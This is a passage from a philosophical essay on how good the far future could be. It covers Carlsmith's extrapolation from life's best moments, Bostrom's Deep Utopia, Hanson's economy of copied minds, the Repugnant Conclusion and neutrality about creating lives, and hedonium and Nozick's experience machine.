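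Sublime utopias avoid that mistake by pointing to something beyond present understanding, as when a believer describes heaven as eternal union with God. But the further they go in this direction, the less content they have, and it's much harder to look forward to something incomprehensible than to seeing your family again in heaven.

Carlsmith extrapolates from life's best moments to give the idea of a far better life some content. A moment of love, discovery or beauty can make ordinary life seem like sleep. It fades within hours, under what Bostrom's narrator calls the "soot" of ordinary life, and afterwards it's hard to remember how good it was. But it happened in a physical brain, so life can be at least that good. Carlsmith argues that it could be far better. A human brain uses little power and sends signals at a few hundred metres per second at most, far below the physical limits. Small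 changes in brain chemistry already make an enormous difference to how life feels, and fairly small differences in brain size and structure separate monkeys from humans. Carlsmith expects that a civilisation that explored the possibilities carefully would find much better states than anyone has yet experienced.

It's hard to deny that a whole life could be as good as its best moments. Extrapolating further, to larger or cleverer minds, is plausible but shakier, because such minds needn't be happier. Rethink Priorities' *Differences in the intensity of valenced experience across species* examines whether some animals feel more intensely than others. Many of the traits grouped as cognitive sophistication plausibly affect intensity, but often nobody knows whether they raise or lower it.

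Carlsmith's best guess is that if the argument fails, it fails for ethical reasons. There may be vast room for stranger and more intense minds, but humans may be unable to value anything so different from what they have now. Someone who likes sugar in their tea doesn't want a thousand spoonfuls, and perhaps love and understanding are like that. A hedonist can't accept this comparison, since hedonism holds that more pleasure is always better. For everyone else it's a real possibility, and no discovery about brains could rule it out.

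Anders Sandberg, a futurist who worked with Bostrom at Oxford, suspects the opposite. In the interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space, whether civilizations age*, he suggests that new kinds of value may appear with new kinds of mind. Pleasure and pain came first, and justice began to matter only once some animals could think about it. Later minds might discover something more important than all the earlier values together. If so, we have little idea how good the future could be, and for the same reason we can't check whether he is right.

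### How much experiences differ in intensity

Carlsmith's method looks more promising if the best moments are already far better than ordinary ones. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy propose in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* (2023) that the most intense human pleasures and pains are at least a hundred times as intense as the mildest. The usual 0-to-10 scales, read literally, allow for a factor of only ten.

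They ran a small survey in 2019 on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Removing 13 responses that looked like the work of bots left 97 adults. Each recalled the most pleasurable and most painful experiences of their life, rated them from 0 to 10, and said how many times as intense the top experience was as the second. For both pleasure and pain, the median answer was that the top experience was twice as intense.

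To get from there to a factor of a hundred, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy imagine starting at the top and halving at each step. They estimate that this would take about six steps. The number is closer to seven, since six doublings make only 64, but that is still very few for the whole range of human feeling. The weakness is the assumption that the steps are equal. The survey didn't ask anyone to compare their best experience with a mild one, and the gap between the top two may be unusually wide, just as the richest person in a town is often much richer than the next richest.

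The ratios also disagreed with the respondents' own scores. Someone who rates two experiences 10 and 8 implies that the first was 1.25 times as intense, but might then describe it as twice as intense. Among the answers about pleasure that were clear enough to compare, 88% had a mismatch in this direction. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy think people use most of the scale for everyday feelings and then squeeze the extremes into the last point or two. However, they admit that some respondents may have exaggerated or may be unable to put numbers on feelings. Memory is also a problem, since people reshape their memories over the years.

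Gómez-Emilsson and Percy also simulated people whose experiences followed either a normal distribution or one with more extreme cases, and the second matched the survey answers better. But they first rescaled all the results to run from 0 to 1, so they compared only the shape of the answers, and a few people who tend to give big numbers could produce a similar shape. Gómez-Emilsson's institute paid for the survey, which he and Percy call a pilot. In *Measuring the intensity of emotions*, Reisenzein and Junge describe a method that could do better. They ask people only which of two differences in feeling is larger, and calculate the intensities from many such judgments, so nobody has to say that one joy was "three times" another.

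If the hypothesis is right, someone who rates their happiness at 8 out of 10 may be much further from the top than the number suggests. The same goes for pain, so a mind with a greater capacity for joy might also be able to suffer more than any human has.

### What would be left to do

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) asks what people would live for if technology could do everything. It describes a series of increasingly extreme utopias. In Daniel S. Smith's summary for the *Times of Israel*, the first has better government and culture, the second has abundant resources, and in the third nobody has to work. The next is a "post-instrumental" utopia, in which no practical task needs human effort. *The Independent* describes a further stage, the "plastic" utopia, where people can also reshape their own minds at will.

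Bostrom calls the loss of jobs shallow redundancy, and he thinks people could cope with it. Hammerton (2024), reviewing *Deep Utopia*, says Bostrom's answer is a leisure culture that teaches people to enjoy art, sport, nature, games and conversation. Such a life may be hard to picture, but another review, Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024), points out that someone in 1800 might have found the leisure of today's children and retired people just as hard to picture.

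Deep redundancy is worse, because leisure activities lose their point too. There's no need to exercise if tiny robots can condition your body while you sleep, or to study if a machine can put the knowledge directly into your brain. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* explains that many activities that seem valuable in themselves depend on being useful. Even parenting is at risk, because if a child would be better off with an AI nanny, a parent who insists on doing the job is choosing something worse for the child.

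Bostrom proposes five "rings of defence" against futility. The first is pleasure, which doesn't need a purpose. The second is the richness of experience, such as a deeper appreciation of beauty or of quantum physics. The third is activity done for its own sake. The fourth is artificial purpose, like that of climbers who refuse to go up Everest by helicopter. The fifth is that some acts matter because of who does them, so a gift for someone you love isn't the same if a machine makes it instead of you.

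Some people will still insist on making a real difference to someone. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, thinks the book's suggestions become gimmicky here. For example, one person could pledge to be sad unless another climbs Everest, which would give the climber somebody to save and the sad person the satisfaction of giving the climber a purpose. More natural examples are religious duties that nobody else can perform for you, or a dead grandmother's wish for her descendants to remember her.

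Alexander doubts that even sport and religion would survive. Weightlifting is exciting partly because nobody knows exactly how much a given person could lift with perfect training. If a computer could work that out from their genes, there would be little reason to hold the contest, and if athletes could buy new bodies, the richest would win. Interest in chess has grown since the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, as The Economist notes in *If AI advances mean machines can do the work*, so a game can survive machines that play it better. But human chess players still don't know which of them will win, and Alexander expects that uncertainty to disappear. He prefers an idea that Bostrom mentions only in passing, zones where utopia's technology doesn't work. A climber who fell into a crevasse there would really die, although somebody would have to decide what to do when a dying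 climber begged for rescue.

The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a fully meaningful life has to produce something of value. Nobody could do that if all effort were redundant, so by his theory all of this would fall short. Bostrom answers that a virtuous person can still love and appreciate what is good, and that utopia would contain more good things to love. Hammerton finds this theory reasonable but objects that Bostrom doesn't defend it systematically against its rivals, or say how much pleasure and beauty would make up for a loss of meaning.

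A hedonist would see no loss in deep redundancy, while an objective-list theorist who values achievement would see a real loss, though probably one smaller than the gains in health, friendship and understanding. Few people think a happy retired gardener's life has lost its value because a professional could grow better roses.

### Whether a very long life would become boring

The best-known argument that a very long life would become boring is in Bernard Williams's paper "The Makropulos Case" (1973). The paper takes its name from an opera about a singer who drinks an elixir, lives for another 300 years and then refuses a second dose because nothing interests her any more. Williams thinks anyone who lived long enough would end up like her.

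Gorman reconstructs the argument in *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited* (2016). A person's reasons to go on living come from what Williams calls categorical desires. Wanting to care for your child is one, but wanting to eat whenever you're hungry isn't, because that only matters if you're going to be alive anyway. Williams assumes that every categorical desire runs out in a finite time, and that a person's character limits which new ones they can take up. So anyone who lives forever eventually has none left. Their boredom is then an accurate perception that nothing remains for them to care about.

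The philosopher Aaron Smuts replies that people acquire new interests as old ones fade. Gorman thinks Williams can allow for this, because someone might have endless hobbies to choose from and be unable to care about any of them. Taking up Japanese only because you need a reason to live doesn't give you one. Gorman sees more hope in desires that never run out. Jeremy Wisnewski imagines a musician who wants to master every instrument while people keep inventing new ones, but Gorman points out that the new instruments would have to keep differing in interesting ways. Gorman concludes that some people might enjoy living forever, but that nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them.

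This is a weaker objection to the future in Bostrom's letter than it might seem. Williams's argument is about lives that never end, and a person who had enjoyed ten thousand years could choose to stop. It also assumes that a person's character sets limits, whereas the letter proposes changing people's characters. Williams would reply that someone has little reason to look forward to the life of a future self with wholly different desires. But in a passage that Gorman quotes, he allows that a person might recover an interest in such a future if they could see the series of changes leading to it. Such a series is close to the gradual growth that Bostrom's narrator describes.

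Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, thinks boredom is worth keeping. His essays on "fun theory", from 2008 and 2009, ask what would make a very long life worth living. One discusses Peer, a software person in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who has altered himself to love carving table legs and has made 162,329 of them. Peer isn't bored, but many readers feel that something has gone badly wrong. Yudkowsky would rather people kept learning things that are new at a deep level. A mind that stays the same size might run out of such things, so it would have to grow. He also wants people to solve problems for themselves. He objects to the society in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, where huge artificial minds make the decisions that matter and humans become minor characters in their own civilisation.

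Bostrom is less worried about repetition. Great insights might run out, but he suggests, in a passage Alexander quotes, that your 162,330th cup of tea, on your 200th birthday, may be as good as one you drank a century earlier. (The number seems to be a reference to Peer.)

### Why descriptions of utopia put people off

If lives could be so good, it's strange that descriptions of them are so unappealing. George Orwell's essay "Can Socialists Be Happy?" (1943) argues that descriptions of happiness convince readers only by contrast. The Cratchits' Christmas dinner in Dickens is moving because the family is poor and Christmas comes once a year. Orwell compares the inventors of utopias to a man with toothache who thinks happiness means not having toothache.

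Karnofsky argues in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* that utopias sound dull because conflict and challenge are a large part of what makes stories, jokes and friendships work. They also sound homogeneous, since a writer who describes one way of life in detail seems to be imposing it on everybody. And they sound alien, because people value many things about their present lives that they couldn't easily list, so an invented world always seems to be missing something. In B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two*, people work four hours a day and spend the rest of their time on things like music, chess and tennis. Each detail sounds like an improvement, but Karnofsky can't help picturing fake smiles and half-hearted tennis. A writer can avoid this by promising only freedom and choice, but that leaves readers little to picture, as with sublime utopias.

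Karnofsky also collected descriptions of utopia from existing books, added some of his own, and had several hundred people rate the most appealing ones on a five-point scale. None averaged as high as 4. The highest-rated was a world in which people may do anything that doesn't interfere with others, technology has made everyone rich, and everyone feels happy and fulfilled. A version without the wealth and happiness still came third. A utopia built around government scored very poorly, even though most respondents were on the political left.

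Single features scored much higher than whole worlds. In *Visualizing Utopia*, Karnofsky reports averages of at least 4.5 for a world where nobody goes hungry, one without violent conflict and one without discrimination by race or gender. People seem to agree much more about what to get rid of than about what should replace it. The scores for whole worlds partly depend on how well the short descriptions were written, so they can't show how much people would like living in those worlds. The highest-scoring whole world is also close to common-sense utopia, and its description mentions no new kinds of mind.

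Yudkowsky thinks a truly good future should frighten us. In "Eutopia is Scary" he imagines bringing Benjamin Franklin to the present. Franklin would probably agree that life had improved, but he would also be amazed, disgusted and frightened. That is a good reason not to dismiss a future because it's disturbing. But a dreadful future would have frightened Franklin too, so we can't tell from our fear whether a future is good or dreadful.

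Karnofsky adds that someone from 300 years ago who lived through all the changes one step at a time might feel fine about the result. But people also got used to slavery, so feeling fine about a change doesn't show that it was good. The economist Robin Hanson makes a related complaint in *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He says Bostrom's book has little to offer people who want honour, victory over their enemies or countless descendants, all of which many past societies prized. Hanson thinks futurists tend to combine wildly advanced technology with values quite close to their own, even though those values would have seemed odd a few centuries ago and may seem odd again.

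So a failure to imagine a good future is weak evidence that none is possible. The apes couldn't have imagined music or mathematics, but that had no bearing on whether these were worth having. People who reject a utopia aren't always failing to imagine it, though. Anyone can understand the offer of unvarying pleasure, and many people turn it down because they think it leaves out most of what matters. They may be wrong, but changing their minds would take an argument about value. The difficulty of imagining a wonderful future also gives us no reason to believe in one. We have to base that belief on what the best human moments suggest about minds that nobody has built yet.

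Karnofsky's favourite utopia lets people choose between worlds. Everyone starts in a waiting room with four doors. One leads to today's world without its plainest evils, one to constant pleasure, and the other two to worlds in between. People can arrange to come back and choose again, and anyone can design a new world and add a door. But being able to come back protects people from a bad choice only if they can still judge the world they have left. Someone who has spent ten years in constant pleasure may want to go straight back in, whether or not it was the best choice.

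## A crowded economy of copied minds

Hanson, who complained that futurists pair wild technology with familiar values, had already tried to do better in *The Age of Em* (2016). The book describes a future full of ems, the software copies of human brains introduced earlier. Trillions of them live in a few hot, dense cities of computer hardware. Nearly all are poor and spend most of their time working. Many readers find this repellent, but Hanson thinks most ems would be glad to be alive.

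The book forecasts what is likely to happen if nobody makes a special effort to prevent it. It assumes that engineers can scan a brain and run it cheaply on a computer, but understand it too poorly to change more than a few details. It also assumes that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive. AI has since advanced so fast that this second assumption now looks wrong, which makes the forecast doubtful. But the book's central argument applies to any minds that can do most jobs and are cheap to copy.

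### Why copying drives wages down

A company that needs a thousand programmers could find one brilliant, hard-working em and copy her a thousand times, as Scott Alexander explains in a review on the blog now called Astral Codex Ten. Suppose programmers earn $50,000 a year and renting an em's hardware costs $100. Each copy an em makes of herself can then pay for her own hardware and have $49,900 left over. Other ems notice the same opportunity and offer to work for $40,000, then for $10,000. Making another copy remains worthwhile until the wage barely covers the cost of running one.

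In an interview with Gizmodo, Hanson gives the wage for each type of job as the sum of three things:

wage = cost of hardware + (cost of training ÷ number of trained copies) + whatever extra it takes to get two ems to compete for the job.

If training a programmer costs $1 million and a million copies split the cost, training adds only a dollar per copy. The last term matters when one person is far better than everyone else and can demand higher pay, which Hanson expects to be rare. He estimates that once a thousand scanned people are competing for jobs and engineers have found a thousand useful tweaks to their minds, almost all wages will be within about a factor of four of the hardware cost.

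Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that wages fall to subsistence whenever population can grow faster than output. The economist Bryan Caplan, in *What's Right in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* (Bet On It), calls this model a colossal failure for biological humans in recent centuries but thinks it would finally work for ems, emulated minds that can be copied like software. Many humans want few children or none, which limits the supply of workers. Even if most ems didn't want to copy themselves, the rest could do so fast enough to fill every job.

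According to a passage Caplan quotes from the book, this result follows only if enough ems are willing to copy themselves and they don't organise to avoid competing. A worldwide limit on copying could therefore keep wages up, but Hanson thinks it would need strong global coordination and extensive surveillance. Talent wouldn't protect anyone, since copying can make the best lawyers as plentiful as janitors.

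Hanson also expects the em economy to double in size about once a month, because factories could turn out workers as fast as machines. In a critique for Econlib (2016), Caplan calls this the book's "single craziest claim". He argues that zoning laws, scarce materials or any crucial task that ems do badly would slow growth, and he would be amazed if ems even doubled today's growth rate. He may well be right, but slower growth wouldn't keep wages up, because the number of copies could outgrow a slow economy even more easily than a fast one.

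### Clans, spurs and speeds

Hanson expects most of the workforce to be copies of about a thousand people, because employers would copy only the best workers. All the copies of one person would form a clan with a single name, such as "John". Clan members would trust each other more than identical twins do, and the clan would borrow money, bargain over wages and take part in politics as a unit. Alexander imagines a bar where two friends and the bartender are all copies of Elon Musk, so the bartender already knows what the friends want to drink.

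"Spurs", copies that an em makes for one task and then ends or retires, would do most of the work. Many would exist for about an hour of their own experience. In Alexander's example, a surgeon gets a full night's sleep and the hospital then saves a copy. The copy operates until it is tired, and then the hospital deletes it and starts a fresh one, so no copy ever needs to sleep. Holidays can work the same way. One em stays on permanent holiday, and each morning a thousand copies who remember only holidays do a day's work before someone deletes them.

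To many people this will sound like killing a thousand workers a day. Hanson expects ems to see ending a spur as choosing not to remember part of their own life. Ems who think it is death will refuse to make spurs, and those who don't mind will take the jobs. That explains why the relaxed attitude would become common, but it is no reason to think the attitude is correct.

Ems would also run at very different speeds. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that an em running twice as fast needs about twice the computing power but about the same memory, so the added cost depends on how expensive computing power is relative to memory. Hanson expects cost to be roughly proportional to speed over a wide range, and a typical em to think a thousand times faster than a human. An em could retire cheaply by slowing down. In Alexander's example, full speed costs $100 a year, and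 an em has $10 invested at 1% interest. The ten cents of annual interest pays for a thousandth of normal speed, so the em can live on its savings indefinitely, experiencing about a week every twenty years. But a war could destroy its hardware within what feels to the em like a few minutes.

Ordinary humans couldn't earn wages in this economy, but they would start out owning all of it and could become very rich. Hanson hopes that ems would leave them alone, much as workers today leave pensioners alone. Caplan replies that ems would go through thousands of years of history in one human year. If each generation of ems has a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the risk over a hundred generations is about 40%. Hanson answered on Econlib (2016) that he had offered a "reasonable hope" and no guarantees.

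### Whether these lives would be worth living

Hanson points out that a poor em needn't be hungry, cold or ill, as a poor human may be, and that beautiful virtual surroundings cost very little. Poverty also brings less shame when nearly everyone is poor. Employers would mostly copy people who like to work, and productive people tend to be happier than others. In an example that readers quote in the comments on Overcoming Bias, Hanson describes Jiro, a sushi master who spends most of his life at work. He thinks Jiro's life would be little worse if he were poor but still warm, fed and healthy.

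That is plausible for Jiro, whose devotion has made him better at his craft over a lifetime, but it's less clear for a spur. Hanson says spurs give up the chance to learn from what they do, so most em work would lack one of the things that make Jiro's work rewarding.

Caplan asks why employers wouldn't threaten ems with pain. Hanson replies that such threats seem to help only with routine, physical work, and that they don't drive today's few hundred most productive people, who he thinks are the best guide to what ems would be like. But Caplan points out that most research on motivation concerns workers who are free to quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists weren't, and they built a bomb quickly in fear of execution. Slave owners often punished people for missing impossible targets because they couldn't tell how much each person could do, but an employer with thousands of copies of one worker would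 know exactly. One weapons programme is weak evidence, since its scientists may have had other motives. Still, Caplan is right that Hanson's comparison assumes ems can quit, so whether employers would threaten them depends largely on whether anybody owns them.

Alexander worries more about ems who don't suffer at all. He admits that a utilitarian would find it hard to object to people who are truly happy working eighteen hours a day, but *Brave New World* is a dystopia even though its society has full employment and plenty of food. Employers could suppress an em's sexual desire, apply a stimulant to exactly the right part of its brain and control its reward centre, leaving workers who never have, or want, a thought about anything except the task in front of them.

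In Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson answers that such workers would lose out to more human ones, because breaks improve even motivated people's work, a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and love helps people form lasting relationships. He adds that Alexander writes long essays on top of a demanding job as a psychiatrist, so an em economy would want many copies of him much as he is.

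This is a good reply while engineers can make only crude changes to a mind, but it gets weaker as their methods improve. One of Hanson's readers points out that an em who did the same work with 10% less computing power could take over an industry. Friendship and daydreaming would survive only while they helped ems work well enough to justify the computing power they used, and perhaps the same is true of consciousness. Hanson says he can't offer long-term assurances.

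He asks readers to look at the em world from its residents' point of view before condemning it. Their views would be good evidence about whether they enjoy their lives. But employers would have chosen them partly for their contentment, so their approval couldn't show that nothing important was missing from their lives.

### The Repugnant Conclusion

Even if Hanson is right that em lives are at least mildly good, we still need to know whether a vast number of them would be better than a small number of wonderful lives. Parfit saw that on the total view, however good the lives of ten billion people are, some much larger population would be better, even if everyone in it had a life barely worth living. He called this the Repugnant Conclusion.

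Here is a small version. A society shares 4,000 units of resources equally, and someone with r units has a lifetime welfare of √r − 1. The first unit brings a life up to zero, and each further unit adds less than the one before. With n people, total welfare is

n × (√(4000/n) − 1) = √(4000n) − n,

which is highest when n is 1,000.

| Lives | Resources each | Welfare each | Total view | Critical level of 1 |
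|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100 | 9 | 360 | 320 |
| 250 | 16 | 3 | 750 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 4,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −4,000 |

On the total view, a thousand lives at welfare 1 are nearly three times as good as forty lives at welfare 9. But adding people beyond a thousand makes the outcome worse, because each new person reduces the others' combined welfare by more than the new life adds.

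Competition needn't stop copying at the same point. If an em can survive and work on 2 units, copying could continue until there are 2,000 ems with a welfare of 0.41 each, for a total of 828. If half a unit is enough, there could be 8,000 ems with negative welfare, for a total of about −2,340. The minimum an em needs to keep working may not be enough for a life worth living. So even someone who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion might want to limit copying.

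Better design might remove the conflict between numbers and quality. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Turning the Repugnant Conclusion into Utopia* (2009) blames evolution for making creatures suffer when they have fewer resources than they are adapted to use, and argues that a respectable civilisation would fix this. Suppose engineers could build minds that reach welfare 9 on a single unit, can't run on less and gain nothing from more. The society could then have 4,000 of them, and nobody would have to choose between more lives and better ones. But the conflict returns if such minds can also run on less. If a mind with r units had a welfare of 10√r − 1, it would still reach 9 on a single unit, but the best population on the total view would be 100,000 lives, each with a twenty-fifth of a unit and a welfare of 1. Shulman and Bostrom note that population size is only one of several ways digital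 minds could get more benefit from the same resources.

Rejecting the total view doesn't solve the problem, because Parfit also reached the conclusion by another route, the Mere Addition Paradox. In world A, ten billion people have welfare 100. World A+ adds another ten billion people at welfare 80. It's hard to see how A+ is worse than A, since the new people have excellent lives and nobody in A is affected. In world B, twenty billion people all have welfare 92. B has a higher total, a higher average and no inequality, so it seems better than A+. If B is better than A+, and A+ is no worse than A, then B is better than A.

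The same steps can be repeated from B. Each round doubles the population by adding people who are 20% worse off, then levels everyone to 92% of the earlier welfare. After fifty rounds, there are about 10²⁵ people with a welfare of about 1.5. To resist the argument, someone has to reject one of the steps or deny that "better than" is transitive. A reader of Overcoming Bias rejects the first step because A+ has a lower average and more inequality than A. On that view, creating people with excellent lives can be bad simply because others are even better off.

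### When a life lasts an hour

Population axiologies usually measure welfare over a whole life, so it matters a great deal whether each of Hanson's spurs counts as a separate life. Suppose the 250 people at welfare 3 each live for 3,000 hours and gain 0.001 units of welfare an hour. If spurs that each last one hour replaced them, it would take 750,000 spurs to do the same work with the same feelings. On the total view, the value is still 750. With a critical level of 1, the value falls from 500 to about −749,000, because each spur's life is almost a full unit below the level.

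Perhaps a spur is a branch of its original's life, and its hour counts towards one long life that goes on in many places at once. The huge loss then disappears. Or perhaps each spur's life includes everything it remembers. But then copying someone a thousand times would count their happy childhood a thousand times, and a company could improve the world just by making copies and immediately deleting them, so it seems better to count the childhood once.

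A critical-level theorist could instead set a level for each hour of experience, so that it makes no difference how the hours are divided into lives. But this gives up a natural reason for having a critical level, which is that a life should amount to something as a whole.

### Ways of responding

Some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, argues that several arguments support it, while the case against it rests on a bare intuition that several things could distort. For example, people find it hard to imagine very large numbers. They may also picture a life "barely worth living" as a miserable one, although by definition it is good for the person who lives it. A reader quoted on Astral Codex Ten suggests that such a life might be fairly decent by present standards, since almost everyone in history wanted to go on living. But the same reader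 recognises that evolution would give people a strong wish to survive whether or not their lives were good.

Accepting the conclusion on the total view also means accepting a worse one, that enough barely good lives can outweigh any number of terrible ones. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius calls this the Very Repugnant Conclusion. If Caplan is right about punishment, and a thousand tortured ems each have a welfare of −100, then 100,001 ems at welfare 1 would outweigh them.

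A critical level avoids the original conclusion. In the table, a level of 1 makes the thousand lives worth nothing and favours 250 lives at welfare 3. But adding a thousand people at welfare 0.5 then counts as −500, while adding ten people in agony at −40 counts as −410. The view therefore implies that it would be better to create the ten people in agony than the thousand whose lives are mildly good. Philosophers call this the sadistic conclusion, although *Population Ethics* points out that the name is misleading. The view still counts agony as bad, but it also counts mildly good lives as bad, and enough of them add up to something worse than the agony.

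Variable-value views limit how much good extra people can add, so no crowd of barely good lives, however big, is better than a large enough number of wonderful ones. On the related Saturation View, a million copies of one person would add much less value than a million different people. But for large populations, variable-value views behave like the average view, on which adding a miserable person can be an improvement if everyone else is even more miserable. To prevent that, defenders of these views can count every bad life in full. Then a world with a billion happy people and one miserable person could become bad overall if both numbers grew in proportion, because extra happy lives would add less and less while each miserable life would still count in full.

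Another option is to call the two populations incomparable. On a critical-range view, one population is better than another only if it is ahead at every critical level within some range. Suppose the range runs from 0 to 2. The thousand lives at welfare 1 are ahead of the forty at welfare 9 when the level is below two-thirds and behind when it is above, so neither population is better. This avoids both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusions, but it won't satisfy people who feel sure that a small paradise is *better* than a huge population with barely good lives.

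Several impossibility theorems prove that no population axiology can satisfy all the principles that seem obviously right. In 2021, Stéphane Zuber, MacAskill and more than two dozen others argued in a joint statement, *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, that a theory can imply the Repugnant Conclusion and still be adequate. Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, warns that readers could mistake the statement for a reluctant consensus in favour of the total view, which many philosophers still reject outright. The statement means only that the Repugnant Conclusion can't settle the debate by itself.

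### Whether happy lives add anything

People who, like Narveson, are neutral about making happy people reject the whole comparison. On a standard person-affecting view, an outcome can be better only if it is better *for* someone. An em who would otherwise never have existed has no earlier or alternative level of welfare to improve on, so on this view creating a trillion contented ems doesn't make the world better.

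Caplan asked Hanson to rate some futures from 0 to 10. In his reply, published on Econlib (2016), Hanson gave 2 to a future in which humans never develop AI and eventually die out naturally. He gave 5 to reaching the em era with a decent chance of going further, and lowered that only to 4.9 if biological humans died out a year into the era. Caplan was appalled, and said that no number of ems could make up for human extinction. Hanson answered that a tenth of a point is an enormous loss when the whole scale is so vast. Caplan's reaction is partly about consciousness, since he doubts Hanson's assumption that ems are just as human as we are. But someone who thinks ems are fully conscious could still agree with him on person-affecting grounds, because the humans would lose their lives and no em would be better off for having been created.

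The neutral attitude is hard to state consistently. Mogensen sets out an argument by the philosopher John Broome, which we can apply to one existing human and one possible em:

| Outcome | Human's welfare | Em's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| No copy | 5 | – |
| Poor em | 5 | 1 |
| Sharing | 4 | 4 |
| Boom | 6 | 1 |
| Equality | 5 | 5 |

"Neutral" has to mean that the world with the em is neither better nor worse than the world without it, nor equally good. If creating an em left the world equally good, a world with an em at welfare 5 and a world with an em at welfare 6 would both be as good as the world with no copy. They would then be as good as each other, but the second is clearly better.

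But then neutrality can cancel out real losses. "Sharing" is better than "poor em" because its total welfare is higher and equally divided. "Poor em" isn't worse than "no copy", since it only adds a good life. So "sharing" can't be worse than "no copy" either, even though the human has lost a unit of welfare. Neutrality can also cancel out gains. "Equality" is better than "boom" but no better than "no copy", so "boom" can't be better than "no copy", even though the human has gained. Someone who holds this view might be unable to call an em economy an improvement even if it made every living human richer and harmed nobody.

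Broome concludes that neutrality is false. Other philosophers, including Wlodek Rabinowicz and Jacob Nebel, think people could reasonably give up the assumption that a bad change plus a neutral one must be bad overall. Mogensen notes that giving it up also helps answer the common objection that people who think only bad lives count should want humanity to die out because some future lives will be miserable. That objection relies on the same assumption.

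MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) rejects neutrality about creating happy lives, and *Population Ethics*, a chapter he wrote with Chappell and Meissner, argues against it. If happy lives count for nothing, creating a world of wonderful lives is no better than creating one of barely good lives, and a world where nearly everyone flourishes but a few people have a dreadful disease is worse than a barren rock. Calling happy lives incomparable with their absence avoids these results, but it also rules out saying that the flourishing world is *better* than the rock. The chapter calls any view with that result too nihilistic to take seriously.

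Plant thinks MacAskill's book overlooks a real difference between future people and people who are far away. Distant strangers exist whatever we do, but most people in the far future are hypothetical, and it's unclear how anyone could benefit or harm a person who might never exist. As an example, Plant asks whether we can harm James Bond. Our choices also affect who is born, so a policy meant to help future people will usually replace them with different people. Plant adds that many philosophers, such as Johann Frick and Melinda Roberts, still think after serious reflection that neutrality is roughly right.

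The James Bond example seems to prove too much, because an em that somebody plans to create and torture is just as hypothetical as a happy one, yet almost everyone would object to the plan. To explain that objection, a defender of neutrality has to treat bad lives differently from good ones, and it's notoriously difficult to say why. The barren rock example isn't decisive either, because people might prefer the flourishing world for its knowledge and art, or because it continues human history, and not because it is good to create happy people for their own sake.

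MacAskill settles on a low but positive critical level to allow for uncertainty between theories. Plant says this is practically identical to the total view, which is true for human lifetimes but not for spurs. With a critical level of 0.01, the 750,000 hour-long lives described earlier would be worth −6,750, compared with 750 on the total view.

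## A universe filled with copies of one blissful experience

A civilisation that cared only about pleasure would copy whatever feels best, much as employers in Hanson's em economy copy whoever works best, and it would have no reason to keep anything else. It would turn planets, stars and eventually whole galaxies into hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of resources. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Hedonium*, Carl Shulman introduced the word in a 2012 essay, along with "dolorium" for matter arranged to produce pain.

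It's hard to say who would live in such a universe. The most efficient arrangement might be one enormous mind that remembers nothing and feels the same moment of bliss over and over, or countless tiny minds that each feel it once. Neither kind of mind would need to think, act or know that anything else exists. A discussion on the website HedWeb suggests that self-copying probes might spread hedonium around the region where people live, without replacing everyone.

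Hedonism and the total view lead straight to this future when resources are limited. Suppose a civilisation has R units of resources and gives rᵢ of them to use i, which produces eᵢ units of pleasure per unit of resources. Then total pleasure is

r₁e₁ + r₂e₂ + … ≤ R × (the highest e),

and the two sides are equal only if every unit goes to a use with the highest yield. If the best arrangement of matter gives a thousand times as much pleasure per joule as a happy human brain, then keeping one happy person alive costs as much pleasure as a thousand such people enjoy. If two arrangements tie for first place, a mixture of them is as good as either but no better.

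Some defenders think people recoil from such a universe because they can't imagine how good it would be. Qualia Computing's *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (2019) asks whether it is so outrageous, if such bliss is possible, to see the whole history of life on Earth as a stepping stone to it. For the foreseeable future, though, the essay argues that even a strict utilitarian should aim for intelligent minds whose happiness rises and falls in response to information, rather than for raw, uniform pleasure.

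Defenders of hedonium are right that it would be dull only to someone looking at it from outside. But a person could accept that the bliss would surpass anything humans have felt and still think, without any failure of imagination, that a good future needs more than bliss.

### The experience machine

The best-known argument that pleasure isn't enough comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagines a machine that can give you any experiences you like. You would think you were writing a great novel or making a friend, but you would be floating in a tank. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to actually do things, not just seem to, to be a certain sort of person, and to be in contact with a reality that nobody made for them.

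Hedonium would have no autonomy, knowledge or contact with the world. In one respect it's less troubling than the experience machine, since it wouldn't deceive anybody, having no beliefs that could be false.

Hedonism flourished under Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick, but *In Defense of Happiness* observes that most philosophers now dismiss it quickly. Bramble, in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, lists the experience machine among the three objections that did most to turn philosophers against it. Hedonists reply that people may refuse to plug in because they don't trust the machine, because others depend on them, or because they are attached to the life they already have. If people learned that their whole lives had taken place in such a machine, many would hesitate to leave for a real life they knew nothing about, which suggests that contact with reality isn't all they care about.

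A hedonist can also say that refusing shows what people want, not what is good for them. Perhaps people came to want truth and achievement for their own sake because these usually bring happiness. Bramble bases hedonism on an "experience requirement", that something can benefit or harm a being only if it affects its experiences. On this view, if your friends secretly despise you and you never notice any difference, you are no worse off.

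These answers make the experience machine weaker evidence than it first seems. But many people are at least as sure that being secretly despised is bad for you as they are of the experience requirement, so the requirement can't settle the dispute. The evolutionary explanation of our wants doesn't favour hedonism much either, because evolution also gave us our taste for pleasure for reasons unrelated to its value.

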